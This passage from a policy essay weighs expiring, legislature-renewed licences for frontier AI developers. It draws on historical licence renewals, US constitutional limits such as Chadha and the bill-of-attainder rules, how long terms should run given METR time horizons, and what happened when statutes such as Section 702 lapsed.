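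The owner disputed FERC's power to order this, but no court decided the question. In a 1998 settlement, the owner gave the dam to the state, and a local shipbuilder and the owners of upstream dams agreed to pay for most of the work. The upstream owners got more time to build fish passages of their own. Contractors breached the dam in July 1999, and fish soon returned to the stretch of river above it.

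Edwards Dam could produce only 3.5 megawatts, while a large reactor produces around 1,000, so FERC was very unlikely to find the dam too important to lose.

### Why were some refused?

The table puts the five cases side by side.

| Licence | Term | What expiry would end | Who decides | Refusals | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 20 years; no end date after 1853 | Trading monopolies and the right to govern | Parliament | None in four renewals | The company lost its trade in stages and its government in 1858 |
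| Second Bank | 20 years | Its federal charter | Congress and the president | Refused at its first renewal | It continued under a state charter and failed in 1841 |
| Reactors | Up to 40 years, then 20 at a time | Permission to operate | NRC | None; 98 reactors renewed, applications for three withdrawn | Some renewed reactors closed anyway |
| Broadcasters | Three years at first; up to eight since 1996 | Use of a channel | FCC, with appeals to the courts | Rare | A new operator took over the channel |
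| Dams | Up to 50 years | Permission to generate power | FERC | Very rare | The owner of Edwards Dam gave it up, and contractors removed it |

Whether a body kept its licence seems to have depended mainly on whether the public could manage without that body. Parliament took away the East India Company's trade, which other merchants were ready to take over. The Company kept governing India until a rebellion made the arrangement intolerable, because nobody else was ready to do it. The Boston challengers could run a television station, and Maine hardly needed the electricity from Edwards Dam. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, has no ready replacement.

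An available replacement is not enough by itself to make a regulator refuse renewal. Many broadcasters faced willing rivals and kept their licences because the FCC didn't want to punish a station for a merely acceptable record. The review must also be broad enough to permit a refusal. Nuclear regulators look at ageing equipment, and the FCC has had to concentrate on violations since 1996, so an unpopular or overly powerful company can pass either review.

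The Second Bank fits least well. It was large and useful, and losing it did damage. President Jackson refused to renew its charter because he objected to its power and had the votes to win an election on the issue. This is the only refusal in the table by elected politicians, who could ask whether the institution should have such power at all. An agency would probably have renewed the charter with a few conditions. This is some support for having a legislature vote on AI licences, though Jackson's motives and the results suggest that such a vote could go badly.

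Several frontier AI developers currently offer broadly similar products, so a legislature could refuse to renew one developer's licence and expect the others to take on many of its customers. Refusing would be much harder if one developer had pulled far ahead, which is also when its insiders would be most dangerous.

### What a count of refusals leaves out

An owner who expects a refusal can avoid one by withdrawing the application or never applying. Even if all three withdrawn reactor applications are counted as refusals, the refusal rate is only 3 in 101, or about 3 per cent. But that count leaves out reactors such as those at San Onofre in California, whose owner closed them in 2013 without ever applying for renewal. It may also wrongly include Crystal River 3, which had serious damage to its containment building and which its owner would probably have given up on even under a licence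 with no end date.

Condit Dam in Washington State is a better example of a hidden refusal. When its licence came up for renewal, the owner faced demands for fish passages that would have cost more than removing the dam. The owner agreed to remove it, and contractors breached it in 2011. A count of refusals would miss this case because FERC never had to refuse the renewal, but the effect on the river was much the same as at Edwards.

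The choice of cases is biased in the opposite direction. People remember the Second Bank and Edwards Dam because the refusals were so unusual, while most routine renewals leave little trace outside an agency's files. Five famous examples can suggest what makes a refusal possible, but they can't show how likely a frontier developer would be to lose its licence at renewal.

The table's other large omission is the conditions attached to renewals. The East India Company got every renewal in the table, but lost its entire commercial business through them. Reactor owners have had to add inspections and monitoring programmes to get another 20 years, and NRC staff usually check that these are in place before the extra period begins. Dam owners have had to let more water through and build ways for fish to pass. Renewal can therefore change how companies behave even when the regulator approves every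 application.

It is harder to tell how much of this needed an expiry date. The NRC can impose new safety requirements at any time, and Parliament could have legislated against the company's monopoly in any year. The deadline probably helped mainly by forcing a decision. Parliament made careful inquiries into the company's rule before the renewals of 1813 and 1833, and in the twenty years after each it passed mostly minor laws about India. Both the company and its opponents knew when the decision would come and could prepare for it.

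This is an argument for letting a legislature renew some of an AI developer's rights and withhold others. If it can only approve or refuse the whole licence, the record of reactors and broadcasters suggests that it will nearly always approve. A legislature that can amend the terms may instead renew the licence but remove some of a frontier developer's rights, as Parliament did with the East India Company. It should preferably start with the power most like the Company's army.

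## Whose legislature should renew?

Parliament renewed the law that governed the whole army, without voting on whether each colonel could go on punishing his men. A legislature that licenses frontier developers would have to choose between renewing the licensing statute, which covers every developer, and deciding on each company's licence separately, a task it could leave to a regulator.

### Renewing the law or the company

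Parliament had good reasons to renew one general law rather than vote on each regiment separately. Courts martial needed the same rules everywhere, and deciding where to send each regiment was the Crown's job. Many members of Parliament were also army officers, so votes on individual regiments would have invited them to protect their own and vote against a rival's. All the regiments also answered to the king, whom Parliament wanted to restrain, so the loss fell on him if the Mutiny Act lapsed.

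Frontier developers have different owners, so letting the whole statute lapse would stop four well-run companies because of a fifth. The threat of a lapse would also be less credible. In the invented units used earlier, halting one developer's training meant a loss of 5, and legislators put the expected harm of renewing its licence at 20, so they could credibly refuse. Halting all five developers would mean a loss of about 25, which is more than 20, so the same legislators would renew.

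A vote on the whole statute is still the right way to ask whether private companies should be building such systems at all, and on what terms. Decisions about one company need evidence, and somebody has to hear the company's side. The two could fit together like this:

1. Permanent law bans training above the compute threshold, and the internal deployment of unreleased models, without a licence. It also contains the safety duties.

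2. A separate Act lets a regulator grant licences. This power expires on a fixed date unless the legislature passes a new Act.

3. The regulator decides on each company's renewal, using published criteria, and the company can appeal to a court. No licence can outlast the regulator's own power to grant it.

4. Before the legislature votes, the regulator reports on every developer. Lawmakers can then change the criteria for all of them, for example by refusing licences to any company whose chief executive can't be removed.

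The regulator is the weak point, because it could keep renewing a friendly company's licence, and the legislature could then only tighten the criteria or let the whole power lapse. A direct vote on one company's licence would be useful to hold in reserve, but in the United States the Constitution limits how Congress could hold such a vote.

### What the US Constitution allows

The leading case on votes of this kind is the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law then allowed either House of Congress to overrule such decisions. In December 1975 the House of Representatives overruled this one and five others without debate or a recorded vote. Nobody had printed the resolution or given other members a copy.

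The Supreme Court struck the procedure down. When Congress changes people's legal rights, both Houses must pass the measure and present it to the president, who can sign or veto it. So neither a Senate committee, nor one House, nor both Houses acting without the president could block a developer's renewal. An American version of Britain's yearly orders would have to be a joint resolution that goes to the president like any bill.

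The expiry date itself is legally safe, because the Supreme Court listed "durational limits on authorizations" among the controls that Congress may use. The Court also quoted James Madison, who predicted in 1787 that lawmakers would limit the duration of doubtful laws so "as to require renewal instead of repeal".

Madison's answer to a worry about the president's veto applies well here. If a licensing statute has no end date, a president who likes it can veto its repeal, and Congress needs two-thirds of both Houses to override him. If the statute expires, he needs a majority in each House to keep it. But a president who dislikes the statute can veto its renewal and stop the whole industry's training. British governments don't face that problem, because no monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708.

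**Votes that name a company.** The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws by which a legislature itself punishes particular people without a trial. The ban applies to the states as well as Congress. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, considered it after Congress passed a law that named TikTok and barred the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The court assumed, without deciding, that the ban protects companies. It asked whether the law resembled the punishments that legislatures used to impose, whether it had a believable purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress clearly meant to punish. TikTok lost on all three points. The law addressed a future security risk, and TikTok could return to the American market whenever it completed a sale. (The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but it considered only free speech.)

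Congress can also single people out for good reasons. The Supreme Court called former president Nixon "a legitimate class of one" when it upheld a law about his papers, according to Justia's *Bills of Attainder and Ex Post Facto Laws*. In a later case about Iran's central bank, the Court described as "flawed" the assumption that laws must be general, as *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality* recounts. So Congress could probably renew every licence except that of Calder, the invented developer, if it set safety conditions that Calder could later meet. Banning Calder's chief executive from the industry for life would be much riskier. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named officials whom a House committee had accused of subversion.

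Expiring licences closely resemble the temporary waivers in a case the D.C. Circuit decided in 1988. The court struck down a law that stopped the FCC from extending temporary waivers of its rule against owning a newspaper and a television station in the same area. Only Rupert Murdoch's company held such waivers at the time. In the TikTok case, the D.C. Circuit recalled that this law had hit its target "with the precision of a laser beam", when only an accident of timing seemed to separate Murdoch's company from similar ones. If Congress singles out a developer, it therefore needs a reason based on what the company has done or who controls it, not just an approaching expiry date.

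If Congress passes nothing and Calder's licence lapses under a general ban, there is no new law for a court to strike down. Letting the licence lapse is therefore legally safer than voting against Calder by name. This is a little perverse, because a vote puts the reasons on record.

**Due process and property.** Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect due-process challenges to an approval system to be weak, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. This matters more for an expiring licence than for most, so the statute should state that after the end date a developer has a right to a fair decision on renewal but no right to continue. A regulator that refuses one company will need evidence and reasons, whereas Congress, as the D.C. Circuit noted, doesn't have to compile such a record before it passes a law.

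The government must also pay for property it takes. The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's claim under this rule because TikTok still had code, users and a brand that it could sell. If a lapse stopped only Calder's training, Calder would keep its customers and could sell its chips, so its claim should fail too. Custody of unreleased weights would be easier to challenge, because an outsider would hold one of the two keys to Calder's most valuable property. Calder's claim would be weaker if it had accepted custody as a condition of its first licence.

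**Rules on publishing models.** A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech in advance, and American courts treat it more harshly than a penalty afterwards. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it protects the weights, they expect courts to accept an approval system for releases as an "administrative" prior restraint, because companies would get procedural safeguards. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

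Whether the First Amendment permits such licences is far from settled. Dean Ball, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, calls First Amendment questions the most important ones in AI law. He is looking for test cases to show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are protected expression, and thinks it should matter a great deal that the technology is a large *language* model. If courts agreed that creating a model is expression, even a licence limited to training would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

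The TikTok case also bears on how an expiring licence should be designed. TikTok had proposed a switch that would let the government suspend the app temporarily. The D.C. Circuit thought that involving officials in the daily running of a communications platform would raise free-speech problems that a forced sale would not. Chief Judge Srinivasan added that Congress had restricted foreign control of radio since 1912, when it first required operators to hold a licence. Lawmakers can cite that history to defend a licence used to check who controls a developer, but they would find it harder to defend one that let officials supervise what the developer's models write.

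The table gives a rough estimate of how each design would fare.

| Design | *Chadha* | Attainder | Due process and property | Prior restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress renews the licensing statute | Survives | Survives; it names nobody | Probably survives | Safest if limited to training and internal use |
| Regulator renews each company's licence | Survives | Not an issue, since no legislature is punishing anyone | Survives with reasons and an appeal | Same; releases need quick decisions |
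| One House or a committee can block a company | Fails | No need to decide | No need to decide | No need to decide |
| Both Houses vote on a company, without the president | Fails | No need to decide | No need to decide | No need to decide |
| Congress passes an Act that leaves out a named company | Survives | Probably survives if the company can qualify later | Depends on what it loses | Weak if the company's speech was the reason |

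All the designs that survive need a statute, because Congress can't renew, or refuse to renew, a power it never granted. Mark and Scher argue that courts would not let an agency build a licensing system without new authority from Congress. The Trump administration's informal licensing has no such explicit authority, and the executive order of June 2026 disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the approach.

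### Which legislature has the most leverage?

The United States Congress has by far the most power to enforce an expiring licence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have their headquarters in the United States, as do Nvidia and the largest cloud providers. American export controls also cover advanced chips made in Taiwan. Congress could stop a developer from renting computing power, buying chips or winning federal contracts, and it could send inspectors to the data centres.

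American politics is also about to become harder to predict. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, while Trump's term runs until January 2029. He would have to sign any licensing statute, unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode him. All three of the leading bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary he appoints. That gives a Democratic Congress an obvious reason to make the regulator's power expire, and Trump an obvious reason to want it permanent. An end date after January 2029 might suit both sides, since neither knows who will be in office then.

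California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and its frontier AI law, SB 53, is already in force. Its legislature could license what these companies do at their headquarters. But much of the largest training capacity is in other states, such as Texas and Tennessee, and any attempt by California to control it would probably end up in court. The governor is another obstacle, since Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, tougher bill in 2024. CSIS notes that the vetoed bill's requirement for a full shutdown capability has not reappeared in the main state bills that followed.

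Congress could also override California. The draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from requiring a licence to train models, though not from regulating their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's sponsors described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objected that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

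The politics have since moved in the states' favour. The Senate had already voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a broader, ten-year ban on state AI laws (Future of Privacy Forum). In September 2026 ARI and other groups (2026) asked senators for binding federal standards that states could add to, and the leading bills in Congress would now leave stronger state laws in force. An expiring licence in California could therefore serve as a trial, or as a backstop if Congress does nothing. The Trump administration might still fight it, since a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

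The UK Parliament could copy the army's arrangement almost word for word, because *Chadha* doesn't apply in Britain and no written constitution stops Parliament from naming a company. But Google DeepMind is the only leading frontier developer based there. Parliament could license the work of DeepMind's staff in London, and losing them would set the company back, but its American parent, Alphabet, would still own the models and most of the computers, and could move the project to California. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government also wants international agreement before it introduces an AI law of its own, though Parliament is pressing it to strengthen oversight at home.

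The European Union's strength is its market of about 450 million people. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to that market or withdraw it entirely. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The Commission can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. But restricting market access does little against the threat from insiders because, like a ban on release, it doesn't affect models that a developer keeps to itself.

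| Legislature | Strongest lever | Main gap | Who can stop a renewal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Headquarters, chips and cloud | Developers abroad | Either House, or the president unless overridden |
| California | Headquarters and staff | Training in other states; Congress can override it | Either House, or the governor unless overridden |
| UK Parliament | DeepMind's staff in London | The parent company and most of its computers | The Commons; the Lords can delay a bill |
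| European Union | Access to its market | Models used only inside American companies | The European Parliament, enough member governments, or the Commission, which has to propose the law |

If only one legislature adopts the scheme, it should be Congress. Other legislatures could still make an American licence more valuable by requiring one from any developer that wants to sell to their citizens.

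### People abroad who have no vote

About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. The rest would have no say in a vote by Congress, even though an AI-assisted seizure of power in Washington, or a cyberattack using an American model, could harm them.

The Mutiny Act had the same defect. It made the king seek Parliament's consent, but the American colonists had no members in Parliament. In 1765 Parliament used an extension of the Act to make the colonies house and supply his troops. Eleven years later, the colonists complained in the Declaration of Independence that the king had kept standing armies among them "without the Consent of our legislatures".

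Comparing H and C shows how this could go wrong with AI. Suppose renewing a developer's licence carries an expected harm of 20, 16 of it to people abroad, while a lapse would do Americans 5 of harm. Members of Congress who count only their own voters will compare 4 with 5 and renew. A world parliament would count the full 20 and refuse. The distortion is worst for models that endanger foreigners more than Americans, such as those an intelligence agency might want.

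Other countries could respond in three ways, none of which is known to exist for expiring AI licences.

With **reciprocal recognition**, each country would accept the other's licence instead of issuing its own. A developer licensed in the United States could operate in Britain, and the British permission would lapse on the same day as the American one. In return, the American regulator would share its inspection reports, and Britain could end recognition early. Companies might settle in whichever country renewed licences most easily, as shipowners register ships in countries with lax rules. To prevent this, countries would have to agree on minimum standards for renewal, including a real vote by a legislature.

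**Market-access conditions** don't need the agreement of the developer's home country. The EU could refuse to admit a model unless its developer held a current licence at home and had let European inspectors see how it used its unreleased models. This would give Europeans some leverage over internal deployment, which a simple ban on sales would not. As usual with such threats, it would hurt European hospitals and firms too. A small country acting alone would probably get nothing, because the developer could afford to lose its market.

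An **international body** could inspect developers and report to every government before each renewal, but it probably should not vote on renewal. Its officials would be only distantly accountable to voters, and governments with frontier developers would try to control appointments. But Congress would find it awkward to ignore a public report that Calder's management had hidden a model from inspectors, even if the likely victims lived abroad.

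Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is the current opportunity for such an agreement. In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four proposed guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

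Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. A chief executive with a perfectly obedient model would satisfy it, so the principle doesn't address the problem that expiring licences are meant to solve. Burnham's proposals on openness and independent checks are more useful, because they would provide information that a legislature needs before it votes. Burnham also argues that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. Negotiators could build on this by asking every country with a frontier developer to promise that the developer's permission will expire unless that country's legislature renews it.

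That would be a lot to ask of the G20, whose declarations don't bind anyone. China's legislature also does not refuse what the Communist Party wants. A common form of report on who controls each developer and how it uses unreleased models looks like a smaller, more realistic step. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which could include the form in the proposed international standards it is due to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Any legislature could use the form, whether or not its country's licences expired.

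### Would developers move abroad, or foreign rivals gain?

Frontier developers could threaten to leave any country that gave their licences an end date. The threat's credibility depends on what they would have to move.

Chips are the hardest to move. Calder's 60,000 chips would need about 80 to 100 megawatts of power, plus buildings and cooling that take a year or more to arrange. The US government could also refuse to let the chips leave. The Gulf states are the most plausible hosts because they have money, energy and plans for enormous data centres, but they too depend on American chips and export licences.

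Staff can move more easily, though many own shares, have families near San Francisco or London, and have friends at rival companies there. A developer that lost half its researchers by moving might fall further behind than it would during a short lapse in its licence. Most customers would stay where they are, so if the United States and the EU both required a current licence from anyone selling a frontier model, a company that moved to Abu Dhabi to avoid licensing would still need a licence to reach its main markets.

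Weights are the exception, because a developer that expected to lose its licence could send its best model to a foreign subsidiary in an afternoon. Lawmakers therefore need to ban such transfers from the start of the licence, and to treat moving the company abroad as a change of control that needs approval. Senator Josh Hawley proposed similar limits for China in a bill he introduced in January 2025. It would bar American developers from advancing AI there and ban exports of AI technology to the country, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

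These obstacles are much greater in the United States than elsewhere. If Britain alone adopted expiring licences, Alphabet could move DeepMind's most sensitive work to offices and data centres it already has abroad. Developers could move from California to Texas without an export licence, so California would face a milder version of the same problem.

Foreign competition is the more serious objection, because a Chinese developer could keep training, without having to move anywhere, while an American one waits for Congress. Nobody outside China can be sure how much this would matter. The law firm Paul Weiss observed in July 2026 that other developers tend to catch up with whoever makes an advance first, and that Americans have little insight into what China has or is about to have.

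The size of the loss depends heavily on whose permission lapses. Suppose the best Chinese developer is six months behind the best American one. If Calder alone stops for 45 days, other American companies keep working and the national lead hardly changes, unless Calder was far ahead of them. If the licensing statute lapses and everyone stops, the country loses up to a quarter of its lead in 45 days and has none left after six months. This is another reason for a regulator to decide on individual companies, and for Congress to let the whole statute lapse only when it has lost confidence in the industry or its regulator.

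Chip controls would slow a Chinese rival during a lapse, but some chips still reach China. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted there through a company called Megaspeed, and Hashim and colleagues report that he denied having known about the diversion. The more chips get through, the more a Chinese rival could gain on American developers during a lapse, and the less willing Congress will be to allow one.

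## How long should a licence last, and what if lawmakers miss the date?

The British army changes slowly enough for Parliament to leave five years between Armed Forces Acts. A frontier developer's models can change a great deal in one year, which favours shorter licences. But a company that builds a data centre wants to use it for long enough to recover the cost, and a short licence might expire before then. Short licences also need renewing more often, and Congress misses deadlines fairly often.

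### How much could change during one licence?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50 per cent reliability. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and estimated each model's horizon from the results. The horizon refers to the time people take, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

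Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached up to 27 hours. If that rate held, horizons would grow over T months by a factor of

2^(T/3.6)

At 3.3 doublings a year, the length of the tasks a model can complete would grow 10-fold in one year, 100-fold in two and about 100,000-fold in five. Starting from 27 hours, a model would reach tasks of about seven working weeks after one year, 16 working months after two, and more than a thousand years of one person's work after five. The measure would stop working long before then, because nobody can time a person on a task that long.

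All of this is extrapolation, and small errors in the rate compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never moved by as much as 10 per cent. Even so, a doubling time 10 per cent longer would cut the five-year growth to about 36,000-fold, and one 10 per cent shorter would raise it to about 375,000-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though at METR's rate that is only about four months of progress.

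The rate has also changed before. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a historical doubling time of about 210 days, falling to about 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At 210 days, horizons would grow about 400-fold in five years.

Equal multiples may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the next tenfold step, from 30 minutes to five hours. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's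 and 41 times as long as Google's.

But people who expected slower progress on METR's tasks have mostly been wrong. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The LessWrong essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted early in 2026 that growth would probably slow that year or the next, but in November horizons were still growing about 10-fold a year.

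None of this measures how useful a model would be to someone planning a coup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the recent acceleration appears mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Hacking is more like those subjects than political strategy is, so an insider's advantage might grow quickly in hacking but slowly in political strategy.

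Lawmakers should therefore decide how much growth they will tolerate between reviews and derive the term from that, which is safer than basing it on the 100,000-fold figure. If they will tolerate 10-fold growth, the term should be one year at METR's current rate, or a little under two years at the old 210-day rate. Parliament's five-year cycle looks too long in both cases.

### What would short terms cost investors?

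Suppose a licence lets a developer earn r a year, investors discount future income at 10 per cent a year, and each renewal carries a 5 per cent chance of refusal that ends the income permanently. A licence with a term of T years is then worth

V = r·A/(1 − 0.95·e^(−0.1T)), where A = (1 − e^(−0.1T))/0.1

rA is the value today of the income from one term. When the term ends, the developer has a 95 per cent chance of starting an identical one, so V = rA + 0.95·e^(−0.1T)·V. Solving for V gives the formula. The table shows the results alongside the growth in time horizons during each term.

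| Term | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 210 days | Value of the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3-fold | 6.8r |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold | 8.2r |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 37-fold | 8.7r |
| 5 years | 100,000-fold | 400-fold | 9.3r |
| No expiry | No limit | No limit | 10r |

On these assumptions, yearly renewal costs investors about a third of the licence's value. Extending the term from one year to two adds 1.4r, more than the 1.1r added by extending it from two years to five.

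The model probably overstates how much short terms reduce a licence's value, because it gives every renewal the same chance of refusal. Under this assumption, a developer with yearly renewals has a 23 per cent chance of losing its licence within five years, while one that faces a single decision at the end has a 5 per cent chance. In practice a legislature would find more to object to after five years than after one. If the chance of refusal were instead 5 per cent for each year of the term, compounded, a five-year licence would be worth 7.4r, only slightly more than the 6.8r for a one-year licence.

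A licence's value also depends on how much income the developer would lose after a refusal. If it could keep half its income by serving existing models, a one-year licence would be worth 8.4r. AI chips go out of date, so their owner needs assurance for only a few years. Chips that earned a steady income for five years and then nothing would lose about 9 per cent of their value under yearly renewal, instead of a third.

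On the other hand, the formula leaves out lenders who charge more when a borrower's licence is about to expire, and customers who won't sign a contract that runs past the expiry date. A developer might also rush to train as much as possible before each expiry, which would be bad for safety and is hard to quantify.

### A longer licence with short authorisations for training

The army's timetable combines two terms, with an Act every five years and an order every year in between, and a licensing law could do something similar. The company's licence would last several years and cover its data centres, its services and its general fitness to hold powerful models. Each training run above the compute threshold would need a separate authorisation from the regulator, valid for no more than a year. Calder, the invented developer, needs 200 days for its run, so one authorisation would be enough. At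 METR's rate, models' time horizons would grow by a factor of about three and a half during the run.

If 30 per cent of Calder's income depended on yearly authorisations and the rest on a five-year licence, the combination would be worth about 8.5r on the assumptions above. Investors would have reasonable security, and the regulator could respond to new models quickly.

The drawback is that officials would make all the quick decisions. Lawmakers would vote only once every five years, and by then the models they had last debated would be obsolete. A shorter gap has a precedent in the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Because the whole House is elected every two years, each new House has to consider the army at least once. If Congress renewed the regulator's power on the same schedule, and company licences also lasted two years, the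 value in the example would fall to about 7.7r. That reduction seems acceptable in return for having every Congress vote on the question.

Authorisations with their own end dates are also better than letting officials call in a licence early if AI has improved faster than expected. The FCC's treatment of ABC is a good reason not to give officials that power.

If licences expired on 30 June of each odd year, a new Congress would have almost six months to prepare. An expiry date of 30 September would fall on the last day of the federal financial year, when Congress is often fighting over a possible government shutdown. A date in December of an even year might leave the decision to members who had just lost their seats.

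### Whom does inaction bind?

If lawmakers miss the date, the result depends on what the expiring law did. A company has to stop if the law permitted it to do something that permanent law forbids, but it becomes freer if the law gave officials the power to inspect or restrain it. Both designs have a sunset clause and may look the same in a bill, but only the first gives a developer a reason to want Congress to act in time.

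An AI law needs permanent powers of inspection as well as the permanent ban on unlicensed training, or a lapse would leave a ban that nobody could enforce. Many federal employees have to stop work in a government shutdown, so the law should also fund the inspectors from licence fees that don't depend on a yearly vote.

Four American statutes show how badly things can go when lawmakers miss the date. Under the first, a federal programme that began in 2007 required plants with dangerous chemicals to guard against theft and terrorism. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired on 28 July, though hardly anyone had voted to end it. Around 3,200 high-risk plants kept operating, but inspectors could no longer enforce security plans or make the plants check new staff against the government's list of suspected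 terrorists. Congress is not known to have revived the programme.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they warn each other, or the government, about attacks. According to DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), it lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown, returned on 12 November, and lapsed again for several days early in 2026. The lapses removed this protection but made nothing illegal. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) records that sharing continued while companies reconsidered their legal risks. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, a network through which health organisations exchange warnings, told Infosecurity Magazine, in *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, that members shared about as much with each other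 as before but became less willing to share with the federal government.

Congress has extended that Act for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026, six days from now. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035. Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

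Export controls stayed in force for much longer after their statute expired. The Export Administration Act lapsed in 1994, came back briefly in 2000, and lapsed again in August 2001. Successive presidents kept its rules in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing the declaration every year, until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. The controls therefore continued without Congress renewing them. To end the emergency, Congress had to pass a resolution, which after *Chadha* the president could veto. A president who wanted a friendly developer to keep training after its licence lapsed might look for a similar workaround. The permanent ban should therefore state that no emergency declaration can replace a licence.

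### Section 702

The latest example is the closest to the Mutiny Act, because the lapse was supposed to restrain the state. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American technology companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702 for ten days, which Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, welcomed as more time to demand that the FBI get a warrant before searching the data for information about Americans. By June, President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to extend the power while that choice stood, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026). An extension failed in the Senate.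 On 11 June the House also rejected a short extension and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and Section 702 expired the next day.

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders, and instructions to companies, in force until their own expiry dates. Companies must still cooperate and are still protected from lawsuits. A secret court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, three months before the deadline. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse.

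Two senior Republican senators also asked the administration to prepare an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Such an order would repeat what was done with export controls, but with more sensitive powers.

The lapse still matters, because the agencies will lose the power in March unless something changes. The delay may be why members of Congress dared to let the date pass, since it limited the immediate consequences of refusing to renew. But it also removed the urgency. Nearly six months later, Congress had still not restored the power, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes an attempt to do so before the newly elected members arrive.

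A transition clause like this would be much more damaging in an AI law. Calder could get a year-long training authorisation three months before its licence expired and keep training for nine months afterwards. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow nearly six-fold in those nine months.

| Statute | Lapse | Who lost something | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-plant security programme | July 2023 | Inspectors | The plants, without compulsory security checks |
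| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | September 2025, and briefly in 2026 | Companies that share warnings | Most sharing, at greater legal risk |
| Export Administration Act | 1994 and 2001 | The Commerce Department | Export controls, under emergency powers |
| Section 702 | June 2026 | Intelligence agencies | Collection, under existing court orders |

In all four cases the main activity continued after the law expired. An expiring licence would work differently only if its drafters closed each of these routes in advance.

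### When an application keeps a licence alive

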